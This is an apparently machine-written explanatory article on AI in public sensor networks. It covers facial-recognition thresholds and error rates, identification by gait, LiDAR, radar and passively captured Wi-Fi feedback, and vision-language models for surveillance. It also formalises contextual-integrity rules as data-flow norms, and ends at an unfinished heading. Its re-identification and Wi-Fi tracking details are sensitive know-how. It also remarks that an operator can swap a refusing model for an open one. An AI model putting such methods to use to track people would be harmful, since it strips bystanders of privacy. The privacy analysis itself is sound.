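# AI in public sensor networks and the interests of the people it observes

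## The people observed, the operator and the conflict between their interests

A public sensor network is a set of connected cameras, microphones, radar units, Wi-Fi receivers or number-plate readers in streets, stations, shops and other places open to the public. Because the sensors are connected, someone can combine their data across places and times. AI software turns the data into information people can act on, such as a count of pedestrians or the name of a man who has just walked past a camera.

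The operator is the organization that runs the network and decides what its AI is for, such as a city, a police force, a railway or a supermarket. The monitored are the people whose bodies, voices, vehicles or devices the sensors pick up, whether or not they know it. The operator chooses the system, pays for it and judges whether it works, usually without involving the monitored. A system can therefore do what its operator wants and still treat the monitored badly. Making it serve them too is partly a problem for AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the right goals, and partly one for privacy engineering and law.

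Two other parties matter. One is the vendor, which builds or sells the software. UK police forces mostly buy their facial recognition from private companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The other is any outside recipient of the operator's data, such as another public agency or a neighbouring shop.

Any of them can learn different things from a sensor reading. Identification links the reading to a known person. Attribute inference deduces a trait such as age, health or mood, with or without knowing who the person is. Re-identification works out who somebody is from data that the operator meant to be anonymous. Once a system exists, its owners may also find new uses for it, which is known as function creep. The same can happen with databases. In 2024 it emerged that UK police had run facial searches on the passport database.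 People had supplied their photographs to it in order to travel, and POST notes that it includes images of over 45 million people.

### From a face to a stop

Live facial recognition checks the faces of people passing a camera against a watchlist. Software finds each face in the footage and converts its features into a string of numbers called a template. It compares the template with those of the people on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. The software discards scores below a threshold that the operator sets, which is 0.6 in some UK police systems. For higher scores, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the software deletes the passer-by's biometric data immediately, and police destroy the watchlist after each operation, according to the Home Office (interior ministry) factsheet *Police use of facial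 recognition* (2025).

If the operator lowers the threshold, the system misses fewer wanted people (false negatives) but flags more strangers (false positives). Passers-by have no way of knowing where the threshold is set.

London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 facial recognition alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and made 962 arrests. POST puts the false positive rate at 0.0003%, evidently as a share of all faces scanned. The ten errors were about 0.5% of alerts, which is still low. The BBC reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, though ten cases are too few to establish a rate for any group.

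Staff can also make errors when they act on the software's alerts. In January 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told a shopper, Warren Rajah, to leave and took his purchases from him. The store used a system from the vendor Facewatch, which raises alerts about people whom that shop or other nearby retailers have reported. According to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*, the alert concerned a different man who was in the store at the time, and staff approached Rajah by mistake. Both companies said that the technology had worked. If so, the episode would presumably count as a success in the 99.98% accuracy rate that Sainsbury's advertises, even though staff removed the wrong person.

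The same weakness appears in American policing, with worse consequences. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, rather than as leads to investigate. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The Home Office stresses that an officer always makes the final decision, but this is a safeguard only if the officer is willing to doubt the alert.

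### Why the usual remedies miss the monitored

Much alignment research is about whether an AI system does what its user wants. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this direct alignment, meaning that the system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. They contrast it with social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who have not agreed to them. Korinek and Balwit give surveillance as one example. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly objects to aligning an agent with a single actor, since this leaves out harm to third parties.

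A camera system that finds wanted people at the setting its operator chose is directly aligned, so there is no malfunction for an engineer to fix. The people it monitors also lack the usual ways users push back. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can rephrase the question, change a setting or cancel the subscription, but a pedestrian has no session or account. Any feedback that reaches the vendor is likely to come from officers or shop staff.

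Some accounts of alignment include outsiders. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts non-users as part of "society" and holds that AI systems should at a minimum not pass certain harms on to it. In *Narrow surveillance*, a study of cameras that detect falls into a harbour, Wiewiura and Nielsen (2026) ask for non-identification, purpose limitation and an alignment of interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) draws on a scheme by Gabriel and Keeling with four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. The category "society" is a problem here because a police force also claims to act for it. A man whom officers wrongly stop is a member of society, but so are the hundreds of thousands who walked by undisturbed, and his interests can easily be overlooked when everyone's are added together.

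The standard remedy in privacy policy is notice and consent, which means telling people what you collect and letting them agree or refuse. This requires that people know about the sensor and have a practical way to refuse. But urban sensors frequently go unnoticed, as *The city isn't uploading me to TikTok* (Todt, Kablo and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the innovation foundation Nesta found that city governments are sometimes unaware of sensors that companies have installed in public space.

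Knowing that they are being observed does not help people much either. Rebecca Williams, in the Belfer Center's *What's so Dangerous About Smart Cities Anyway?* (2020), observed that nobody can individually consent to, or opt out of, their neighbourhood. For *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2026), Alsarih, Omoronyia and Ramokapane interviewed 19 people in Bristol and a financial district of Riyadh. Participants thought consent was important but mostly infeasible. "There's no way to say no," one said. UK police put up signs where they use live facial recognition, and people may cover their faces unless police have made an order against disguises in the area. But a sign gives no choice to someone who lives on the street, and covering a face does not stop a camera from reading a number plate.

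A face-matching camera has to scan a face before it can tell whose it is, so a system that honoured individual refusals would first have to recognise the people who had refused. Consent can work for a service that people sign up to, but not for scanning a crowd.

### What the monitored stand to gain and lose

Monitored people can benefit from the surveillance as well as be harmed by it, and their most obvious interest is in the service it provides. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to find a missing 14-year-old girl at risk of sexual exploitation, according to the Home Office factsheet. She was among the people monitored, as are those a wanted man might attack. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, argues that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*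 (2026).

This competes with people's interest in not being stopped, questioned or thrown out by mistake. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved who he was (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*).

People also have an interest in not being followed, even by a system that makes no errors. An operator learns little about someone from a single sighting at a bus stop, but a month of linked sightings can show where she sleeps, works, prays and sees a doctor. Better software reduces wrongful stops but makes following people easier, so an operator who responds to every objection with an accuracy figure addresses only part of the concern. Tracking also puts free movement and assembly at risk, because people who expect a camera to identify them may stay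 away from a protest. SURVEILLE's *D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4*, from a research project on surveillance and rights, lists expression, association, religion and non-discrimination among the other freedoms that surveillance can affect.

The people observed also have an interest in having a say. The UK has no primary legislation specific to facial recognition. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, an elected member of the Assembly, objected that police were using it without clear legal authority or transparency. Finally, people need redress when something goes wrong. Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of himself to learn that he was not in its database. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

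The people observed weigh these interests differently. In Home Office research from 2025, 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. In interviews by Alsarih and colleagues, people in Riyadh tended to trust the government with their data, and some said that monitoring made them feel safer, while people in Bristol were more uneasy. Some Riyadh participants objected strongly to the capture of women's faces, a concern that the Bristol participants did not raise. The sample is small, and Alsarih and colleagues warn that cultural norms may have discouraged some participants from voicing mistrust.

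Majority support for the cameras matters but does not settle whether to use them, because the people who want them and the people they wrongly flag may not be the same. Korinek and Balwit point to a deeper difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method short of dictatorship turns the preferences of many individuals into a complete and consistent social ranking. Korinek and Balwit propose working with the partial ranking on which nearly everyone agrees. Nearly everyone would agree that finding a missing child is good and that detaining an innocent man is bad, but people disagree about how many children must be found to justify a given number of wrongful detentions.

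### Two settings of one camera

Operators measure the outcomes they want. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reported over 170 arrests in six months in Croydon, south London, and a 10.5% fall in crime on the year before, though that comparison cannot by itself separate the effect of the cameras from other causes. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). An arrest every 35 minutes is a fair measure of police productivity, but it does not account for the people who were observed.

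In this invented example, ten wanted people will pass a camera, and the operator can choose between two thresholds. Setting A is permissive, finding nine of the ten and causing 50 wrongful stops. Setting B is strict, finding seven and causing five. The operator values each find at 10 points and loses 0.2 points of staff time on each wrongful stop. Setting A then scores 9 × 10 − 50 × 0.2 = 80 and setting B scores 7 × 10 − 5 × 0.2 = 69, so the operator picks A. Now suppose that the person stopped also loses 2 points in each wrongful stop, through fear, delay and humiliation.

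| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found, of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Wrongful stops | 50 | 5 |
| Operator's own score | 80 | 69 |
| Harm to people wrongly stopped | −100 | −10 |
| Score with that harm included | −20 | 59 |

The choice reverses, although the software and the street are the same. B would win even if the harm to a wrongly stopped person were much less than 2 points, as long as it was more than about 0.24 points, roughly a fortieth of the value of a find. But the calculation does not always favour caution. If each find were worth 50 points because the wanted people were very dangerous, A would come out ahead again, by 340 to 339.

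British police have faced a real choice of this kind, with a system that searches custody photographs after a crime. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey found that the council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

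It is unclear from that drop how many of the lost matches were correct, so the police may have given up less than it suggests. The harm to people wrongly suggested as matches is even harder to judge. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. The Home Office says that trained staff check every result, and it has bought a new algorithm. Still, the council made its decision with a figure for lost leads and apparently none for this harm.

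### Three ways to correct the choice

One remedy is to count the harm in the objective, as the last row of the table does. Welfare economics does this with a social welfare function, which scores each option by how it affects everyone. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's gains and losses with equal weight. A Rawlsian one scores an option only by the outcome for whoever ends up worst off, so it would give far more weight to the person in handcuffs. Someone must choose the function, measure the wrongful stops and decide how much weight each stop gets. If the operator does all three, it can set that weight at 0.2 and carry on with setting A. Some harms, such as people being too afraid to join a protest, may never be credibly measured.

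A second approach is to forbid certain data flows. A rule could bar the software from sending officers any match below setting B's threshold, which would exclude setting A without requiring agreement on how much harm a wrongful stop does. Other rules might keep face data from leaving the camera, or stop a shop from sharing its watchlist. Korinek and Balwit think rights work this way, fixing a few points of wide agreement and leaving the rest open. Contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the context it came from, offers a method for deciding which flows to forbid. A firm rule also blocks good uses that nobody foresaw. A ban on matching faces in the street would have ruled out the search that found the missing girl in South Wales.

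The remaining option is to give the people being monitored some power over the system, through a vote on whether to buy it, access to the audit log (the record of who queried it, when and for what stated reason), or a right to compensation. Compensation can change which setting the operator prefers. If the operator had to pay 2 points to each person wrongly stopped, its scores would become −20 for setting A and 59 for setting B, and it would choose B out of self-interest. A vote gives less protection, since a majority that expects to gain from setting A can impose it on the few who will be stopped. People can use individual rights only when they know that something has happened. Thompson could bring a legal case against the Metropolitan Police because officers had stopped him, but someone whose movements an operator had only logged might never find out about it.

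## What AI can infer from cameras, radio signals and other sensors

What an operator can log about a passer-by depends on the sensor and its software. Face recognition is the best-known method, but software can also recognise people by their walk, their clothes or the way their bodies disturb a Wi-Fi signal. Most of these other methods follow the same steps as face recognition.

### How software matches a face

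Once the software has found a face in the footage, a neural network produces the template that police systems compare with a watchlist. This template, called an embedding, is a list of usually several hundred numbers. No single number stands for a feature such as the width of the nose. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

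A common way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them. If every arrow has length 1, the cosine is found by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the products. Suppose each face is described by only three numbers, and a watchlist photograph gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). A passer-by whose face gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, and one whose face gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. At a threshold of 0.6, the software reports a match for the first and discards the second. The score of 0.96 measures resemblance, not the probability that both faces belong to the same person. Only testing can show how often strangers score that high.

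The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, so a longer list creates more chances for error. If a stranger has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching any one entry, a list of 10,000 people gives each passer-by roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match.

### Few wanted people, many strangers

A face recognition system that makes one false match per 10,000 people can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose that 50,000 people pass a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. A system that detects 90% of people on the watchlist will find 4.5 of the five on average. It will also produce about five false alerts among the other 49,995 people, so only about 47% of its alerts will be right. An officer who has heard that the system errs once in 10,000 faces could badly overestimate the chance that the man in front of him is on the watchlist.

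The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. With 50 of them, the same system gives 45 true alerts and five false ones, so 90% are correct. With only one, about 15% are correct. A lower false match rate also raises this share. At the 0.0003% reported for the Metropolitan Police, the original crowd would produce 0.15 false alerts, and about 97% of all alerts would be correct. Because the false match rate affects the results so much, auditors need to measure it on a realistic crowd.

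### Recognition without a face

Software can also make an embedding of a whole body, based on its shape, clothing and posture, or of a sequence of frames that shows how someone walks. Computer-vision researchers call matching bodies across cameras "person re-identification", although it can link sightings of someone without naming them. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) compared a face model with a body model on pictures of people in modest dress, which often covers part of the face. The body model did better, and adding the face scores to it made the results slightly worse.

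This is why blurring faces does not make footage anonymous. Clothing, tattoos and background stay visible, and *ReGenHuman* (2026) notes that body-matching models can use them to link images of the same person even when the face is perfectly hidden. Some tools replace the whole figure with an artificial one. They must keep the person's pose and movement for the footage to stay useful, but *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that movement can also reveal identity. It also warns against testing such tools only on an existing recogniser, which may fail because it has never seen altered footage. An attacker could train a new recogniser on altered footage.

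Operators may acquire the ability to track people without asking for it, for example when a police force buys a tool to look for a stolen suitcase. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) examined models for finding a particular object in footage and found that they could also pick out people by their clothes and bags. Extra training to suppress this worked fairly well. When the search used only a person's upper clothing, the score fell from 25.6% to 3.0%, on a scale where 100% means that every correct picture ranks above every wrong one. Searching with a cropped picture of the person brought the score back up to 6.1%.

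Research on gait, the way a person walks, has also moved beyond the laboratory. The test sets in *DPAGait* (2026) include Gait3D, with 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras, and GREW, with about 26,000 people filmed in uncontrolled conditions.

### Thermal, depth, LiDAR and radar sensors

Vendors and researchers often present sensors that record no ordinary picture as the private alternative to cameras. The argument is good for some uses of thermal cameras, which record heat. In *Supervised versus Self-supervised Assistant for Surveillance of Harbor Fronts*, Liu, Philipsen and Moeslund tested one at the harbour in Aalborg, Denmark, as a way to warn of people close to the water. Of 500 test images, 91 showed someone in the danger zone. The software flagged 85 of these, missed six in which the people appeared very small, and raised no false alarms. Detection is harder on warm days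 because a body stands out less from its surroundings.

The system does not need to identify anyone to work. Liu and colleagues did not test whether someone else could identify people from the same images. They chose a thermal camera because it makes recognition difficult, which is plausible at 384 × 288 pixels. But a thermal gait dataset of 153 people has existed since 2006, so researchers have long thought recognition from thermal images worth trying.

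Depth cameras record the distance to each point in the picture. LiDAR measures distance with laser light and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. *LidarGait* (2022) describes LiDAR as more privacy-preserving than cameras and suitable for nursing homes and kindergartens, but the paper's purpose is to recognise people from LiDAR data, and it uses recordings of 1,050 individuals.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *MMGait*. They used five kinds of sensor to record 1,015 volunteers walking a star-shaped route in ordinary dress, with a backpack and in different clothes. They trained models on 300 people and tested them on the other 715. For each test recording, a model picked the most similar recording taken from a different angle. The table shows how often both recordings were of the same person. Random guessing would be right about once in 700 attempts.

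| Sensor | With a backpack | In different clothes | In different clothes, larger comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 99.6% | 58.3% | 38.5% |
| Near-infrared camera | 99.2% | 76.1% | 54.8% |
| Depth camera | 93.2% | 73.7% | 42.9% |
| LiDAR | 94.9% | 79.4% | 55.6% |
| Radar | 26.8% | 23.2% | 3.6% |

After people changed clothes, LiDAR identified them more reliably than the colour camera did, probably because LiDAR measures body shape, not clothing colour. Reducing the colour video to silhouettes narrowed the gap by raising the camera's score from 58.3% to 73.7%. The test in the last column is closer to a real search because it adds other people's recordings from every angle and in every outfit. All five sensors did much worse on it.

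Radar performed poorly on its own. In *MMGait* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the benchmark with 725 volunteers, its accuracy was only 39.5% even when people walked normally. But when Hou and colleagues added radar to camera silhouettes, accuracy after a change of clothes rose from 47.0% to 60.1% on the larger comparison set. An operator who judges each sensor's privacy risk separately would miss the added risk of combining them.

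Other radar studies report better results, but usually with few people. *Beyond Sub-6 GHz* (2025) cites a system with up to 88.6% accuracy among five people, where guessing would give 20%. The radar studies in the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) include some with 10 or 12 participants and one with 125. The survey also describes radar systems for recognising faces. In *Beyond Gait* (2026), researchers used radar to identify people during everyday activities as well as walking, and still called this kind of sensing privacy-preserving. Radar does not take pictures, but "privacy-preserving" is an odd description of a system that identifies people.

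### Wi-Fi as a sensor

A Wi-Fi network can be used to identify people who are not using it. To aim its signal, a modern access point regularly prompts connected devices to measure how its transmissions are arriving and send back a compressed report, known as beamforming feedback. A person walking through the room absorbs and reflects some of the radio waves, which changes the reports. The devices send them unencrypted, so anyone within range can collect them with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password.

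Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, tested whether these reports can be used to identify people. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they recorded 197 people walking past Wi-Fi equipment and obtained usable feedback for 161. They trained a fairly standard neural network on 80% of each person's normal walks, and it identified the right person 99.5% of the time when tested on the rest. It remained reliable when people carried a backpack or a crate of bottles, and was only slightly less accurate with a receiver in the next room. The network could not match recordings of the empty room, made just before each person entered, to the right participant, which suggests that it was recognising people rather than some quirk of the recording session.

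A Wi-Fi network can track people who aren't carrying a phone. Todt and colleagues imagine a state that uses a café's Wi-Fi to watch a route to protests. On ordinary days, it links the way someone walks to the phone in her pocket. On the day of the protest she leaves the phone at home, but the network recognises the way she walks. She might have avoided a street with cameras but not suspected the café. Todt and colleagues also list earlier studies that used beamforming feedback to estimate breathing rates, count crowds and recognise sign language.

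The 99.5% figure would be much lower on most streets. When Todt and colleagues trained the network on one receiver position and tested it on another, accuracy was mostly below 5%, although it passed 25% for two receivers that differed only in height. An operator would therefore need training data for each position. Participants avoided baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heels, and presumably wore the same outfits for the training and test walks, since each session lasted at most an hour. The network could also only identify a walker as one of the 161 people in its training data. In a crowd of 50,000 it would assign one of those identities to every stranger, unless someone added a "none of these" option, which the study did not test.

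Todt and colleagues see no simple defence. Collecting the reports less often barely reduced accuracy, and encrypting them would require changing the Wi-Fi standard.

### Asking a camera questions

A vision-language model takes images or video together with a written instruction and answers in words. Older camera software usually did one job, and a new job meant collecting and labelling pictures to train it again. Now an operator can type a description of what to look for, such as "overflowing trash bin on the sidewalk". That example comes from *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (Torneiro, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 32 studies of uses ranging from rating how walkable a street is to following a person between cameras. The quality of the results varied a lot by task. For example, one system outlined cars far better than trees.

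This makes function creep much easier. A city that installed a camera to detect full bins could start using it the same afternoon to detect people carrying placards, with no new equipment or purchase that might alert the public.

Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, built a system for police investigators that takes one frame per second from a recording and asks a model a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it shows fighting. An officer then reviews the frames the model flags. They tested four fairly small models on 950 real surveillance videos of crimes and accidents, and people checked 5,909 of the frames by hand.

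| Model | Frames showing the event that it flagged | Other frames that it flagged | Processing time saved against playing the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 74% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 91% |

InstructBLIP caught nearly all the relevant frames because it flagged nearly every frame. The time saved is also overstated, since it leaves out the time an officer spends checking flagged frames. Qwen2.5-VL was the most selective, but it missed three-quarters of the relevant frames. Those misses matter less if it catches at least one frame of each incident, and it flagged at least one frame in 67% of the crime videos. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Cavasin and colleagues asked whether a frame "could be interpreted as" showing a crime, LLaVA-1.5 returned "uncertain" for 80% of the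 hand-checked frames.

Running such a system all day would bring back the base-rate problem. On 50 videos of normal activity, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly flagged about 0.07% of frames per question. A camera sampled once a second produces 86,400 frames a day, so each question would bring about 60 false flags per camera per day, before any filtering by the model's confidence. A city with 1,000 cameras would have about 60,000 false flags to check per question each day. All four models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones would probably do better, but they would have to be far better to be suitable for this use.

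These models can also connect facts about a person that are harmless separately. For *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 40 people and created ten images and a written description for each, with details such as a face, an address, travel plans and health records. The tasks included judging whether two images concerned the same person and working from a face to a place and then to an identity. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 87% on these tasks. A version with about an eighth as many parameters also scored 87%, so an operator would not need a large data centre.

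Sun and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability. GPT-5 scored 46%, but it refused 45% of the questions and was right on 91% of those it answered. It may have refused the harder ones, so it might not have scored 91% if it had answered them all. Its refusals rose from 30% to 68% when the researchers set it to reason for longer. Qwen3-VL refused about 1%. The Qwen models are openly available, so an operator whose model refuses too often can switch to one of them.

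MultiPriv shows that models can assemble a profile from tidy, invented records. Real footage is blurrier and may lack the relevant facts, and in a city a model would have to tell apart far more people than the 40 in the benchmark. However, Sun and colleagues did not test models that search outside databases, which would make linking easier.

### What carries over to a street

Live facial recognition is already used on city crowds, and the harbour detector worked outdoors through a month of winter weather. The vision-language models in VESSI worked on real surveillance footage, but it was recorded rather than live. Most of the evidence on recognising people by LiDAR, radar or Wi-Fi comes from volunteers walking a set route. One exception is FreeGait, a dataset of LiDAR and camera recordings of 1,195 people outdoors, used in *Text-guided Feature Disentanglement for Cross-modal Gait Recognition*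 (2026). None of this evidence suggests that an operator could pick a stranger out of a whole city by the way she walks.

Following someone for half an hour is much easier. They are wearing the same clothes throughout, and at each new sensor the software only has to tell them apart from perhaps a few dozen people who could have walked there in that time. The high figures in the backpack column above are therefore more relevant than the low ones for a change of clothes. Matching is less accurate between different kinds of sensor, but it is sometimes still possible. Hou and colleagues matched camera silhouettes to LiDAR recordings correctly 60% of the time when people carried a backpack and 25% of the time after they changed clothes, both against the larger comparison set. A single face match or number-plate reading along the way can then link the whole route to a name.

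## Contextual integrity as a rule for data flows

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed contextual integrity partly to defend the idea that people have privacy in public. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that public surveillance violates a right to privacy because it breaks the norms by which information flows in a particular setting. Some defenders of cameras disagree, since anyone could have seen the people being recorded. Few people would say that a neighbour who sees a woman at a bus stop has invaded her privacy, and these defenders conclude that a camera operator who learns where she is in the same way hasn't either.

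### The five parts of a norm

This theory distinguishes privacy from secrecy. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness loses no privacy, because patients are supposed to tell doctors such things, but she would lose some if the doctor told her employer. The 2004 article separated norms of appropriateness, governing what people may reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, governing who may pass it on to whom. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a patient, who may appropriately discuss her physical condition with a doctor but not her salary.

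Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each norm with five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a location
- the transmission principle, which is the condition for passing it on, such as consent, a warrant or payment

A description of a data flow is ambiguous if it omits any of the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information or the conditions under which it is shared. "The council shares camera data" could refer to publishing a weekly total of pedestrians or to selling records of everyone's movements.

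The parameters also show how the camera differs from the neighbour. The recipient is now an organisation that can store the sighting and combine it with other sightings. The transmission principle has changed too, because the observation is no longer reciprocal. The woman can see her neighbour looking at her, but she can't see who is behind the camera.

### Judging a new flow

If a new flow breaks an existing norm, Nissenbaum presumes it is wrong, but the presumption can be overturned. She compares the old practice with the new one in three respects: who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as fairness and political freedom, and whether the flow helps or hinders the purposes of the setting.

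The last of these sets the theory apart. Suppose employers want to see medical records. Besides weighing their interests against those of patients, Nissenbaum considers that patients who feared exposure might lie to their doctors or avoid them, which would defeat the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can go against the person the information is about. It may justify reporting an infectious disease to health officials even if the patient objects.

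Data flows on a street are harder to judge than those in a clinic because a street has no single purpose. People on one pavement may be commuting, protesting or on their way to an abortion clinic, and the camera records them all. Nissenbaum warns against treating a place as a context, but a camera's software can usually identify only the place. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, reported progress on enforcing norms but found that more work was needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

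### One camera, four flows

Imagine a camera at a pedestrian crossing, run by a city's street-camera office. The office could send out information in four ways.

| | Collision warning | Hourly count | Face search | Sale to an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Driver of an approaching car | Everyone who crossed in that hour | A robbery suspect | Every driver who passes |
| Sender | Camera office | Camera office | Camera office | Camera office |
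| Recipient | Phones within 50 metres | Transport department | Police | Motor insurer |
| Information type | The car's position and speed | One number | When his face appeared at the crossing | Number plate, time and speed |
| Transmission principle | Only if a collision is seconds away, then deleted | Total only, once an hour | Under a judge's warrant naming him | For payment |

The collision warning is like a bystander's shout of "look out". The camera can broadcast it to every phone in range without knowing whose they are. Its transmission principle makes it acceptable, because the system sends a warning only when there is danger and keeps nothing afterwards. If the office stored the positions and speeds for a year, it would have a driving record of everyone who used the road regularly.

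The hourly count is acceptable because of the type of information it contains. A clerk with a hand counter could have produced the same number, and planners have long used such figures. The office should still withhold very small totals, since a count of one at four in the morning may be about somebody a neighbour could name.

The face search depends on the warrant. Without one, an officer could look up a former partner or the organiser of a march, and the rest of the column would be much the same. Nissenbaum uses the warrant required by the US Constitution as an example of a transmission principle, since a judge must find probable cause before authorising the search. But the warrant covers only the suspect. To find him, the software has to compare his face with those of everyone else at the crossing, and no judge has found a reason to search for them. Scanning their faces is a separate flow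 with different subjects, and it needs its own condition, such as immediate deletion of every face that does not match. Even then, people could disagree about whether to allow the search, because Nissenbaum does not say how to weigh the three comparisons.

The sale fails on both its recipient and its transmission principle. Drivers display number plates so that the authorities can trace a vehicle, not so that a company can price their insurance. Careful drivers might gain from lower premiums, but others would probably avoid the crossing if they thought it could cost them money. Some would take side streets with no warning system, which defeats the purpose of a safety camera. Another flow to the same insurer could be acceptable, such as when a driver hit at the crossing asks the office to send ten seconds of footage to support a claim.

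### From norms to software

The five parameters are specific enough to turn into code. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) writes norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and shows that it can express ideas found in US laws on health records, children's online data and financial data. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Datta, 2018) illustrates this with a clause from the financial law. Banks (senders) must notify consumers (subjects) if they share non-public personal information (type) with unaffiliated companies (recipients). The transmission principle is notice, which may come before or after the sharing.

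Barth and colleagues distinguished positive norms, which permit a flow if a condition holds, from negative norms, which permit it only if a condition holds. A flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it. With P for positive norms, N for negative ones, ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", that is:

(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ P₃) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ N₃)

The city could give its camera these six norms:

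- P₁: A warning may go to phones within 50 metres if a collision is seconds away.
- P₂: An hourly total may go to the transport department.
- P₃: A face match may go to the police.
- N₁: A face match may go out only if a judge has already issued a warrant for that person.
- N₂: A face match may go out only if the software deletes everyone else's template within a minute.
- N₃: Personal information may go out only if nobody pays for it.

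N₁ can be written in the notation of Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, who developed the 2006 work further:

send(camera, r, m, t) ∧ tagged(m, q, face-match) → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ warrant(q, t′))

In words, if the camera sends a recipient r a message m at time t, and m contains a face match for person q, then a judge must have issued a warrant for q at some earlier time t′. A fuller version would also require that the warrant had not expired.

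The sale to the insurer satisfies none of the positive norms, so the software blocks it. If the city later added a norm permitting sales to insurers, N₃ would still block them. A police search without a warrant satisfies P₃ but fails N₁. With a warrant, the search satisfies N₁, but the software cannot yet evaluate N₂ because the one-minute deadline for deleting the other templates has not passed.

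Datta and colleagues built an audit program for such cases. It treats each statement as true, false or unknown and returns any part of the policy it could not evaluate. An auditor runs it again when the log has grown. If the log then records the deletion, N₂ is satisfied, but if the minute has passed without a deletion, the operator has broken the rule. The researchers tested the program on simulated logs against the whole US privacy rule for health records.

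Some conditions can never be checked this way. The health rule lets a hospital tell police about a death if it suspects a crime, but no log can show whether anyone suspected one. If the city allowed face searches "only to investigate serious crime", software could confirm that an officer had typed in a reason but not that the reason was true. Datta and colleagues leave such questions to human auditors.

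A more serious weakness for the people being monitored is that the operator labels its own data. Datta and colleagues assume that the sender tags each message with the type of information it contains. If the camera office tagged a list of number plates as an "hourly total", it could send the list to the transport department and pass every check.

Large companies have used simpler rules of this kind. Datta describes a system that Microsoft deployed to check how programs for its search engine, Bing, used data. One rule banned the use of full internet addresses for advertising. About 200 manual labels were enough for the software to label 60% of the data and programs it tracked. But Datta acknowledges that the policies in use were "quite far" from the norms of contextual integrity.

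Rules about flows can also miss function creep. If the transport department starts using its own crossing footage to pick out people who cross on red, the information may not pass to anyone new. Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add data use as a sixth parameter. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded, because a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds it, even if rules restrict data flows between the two.

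### When the operator shapes the norm

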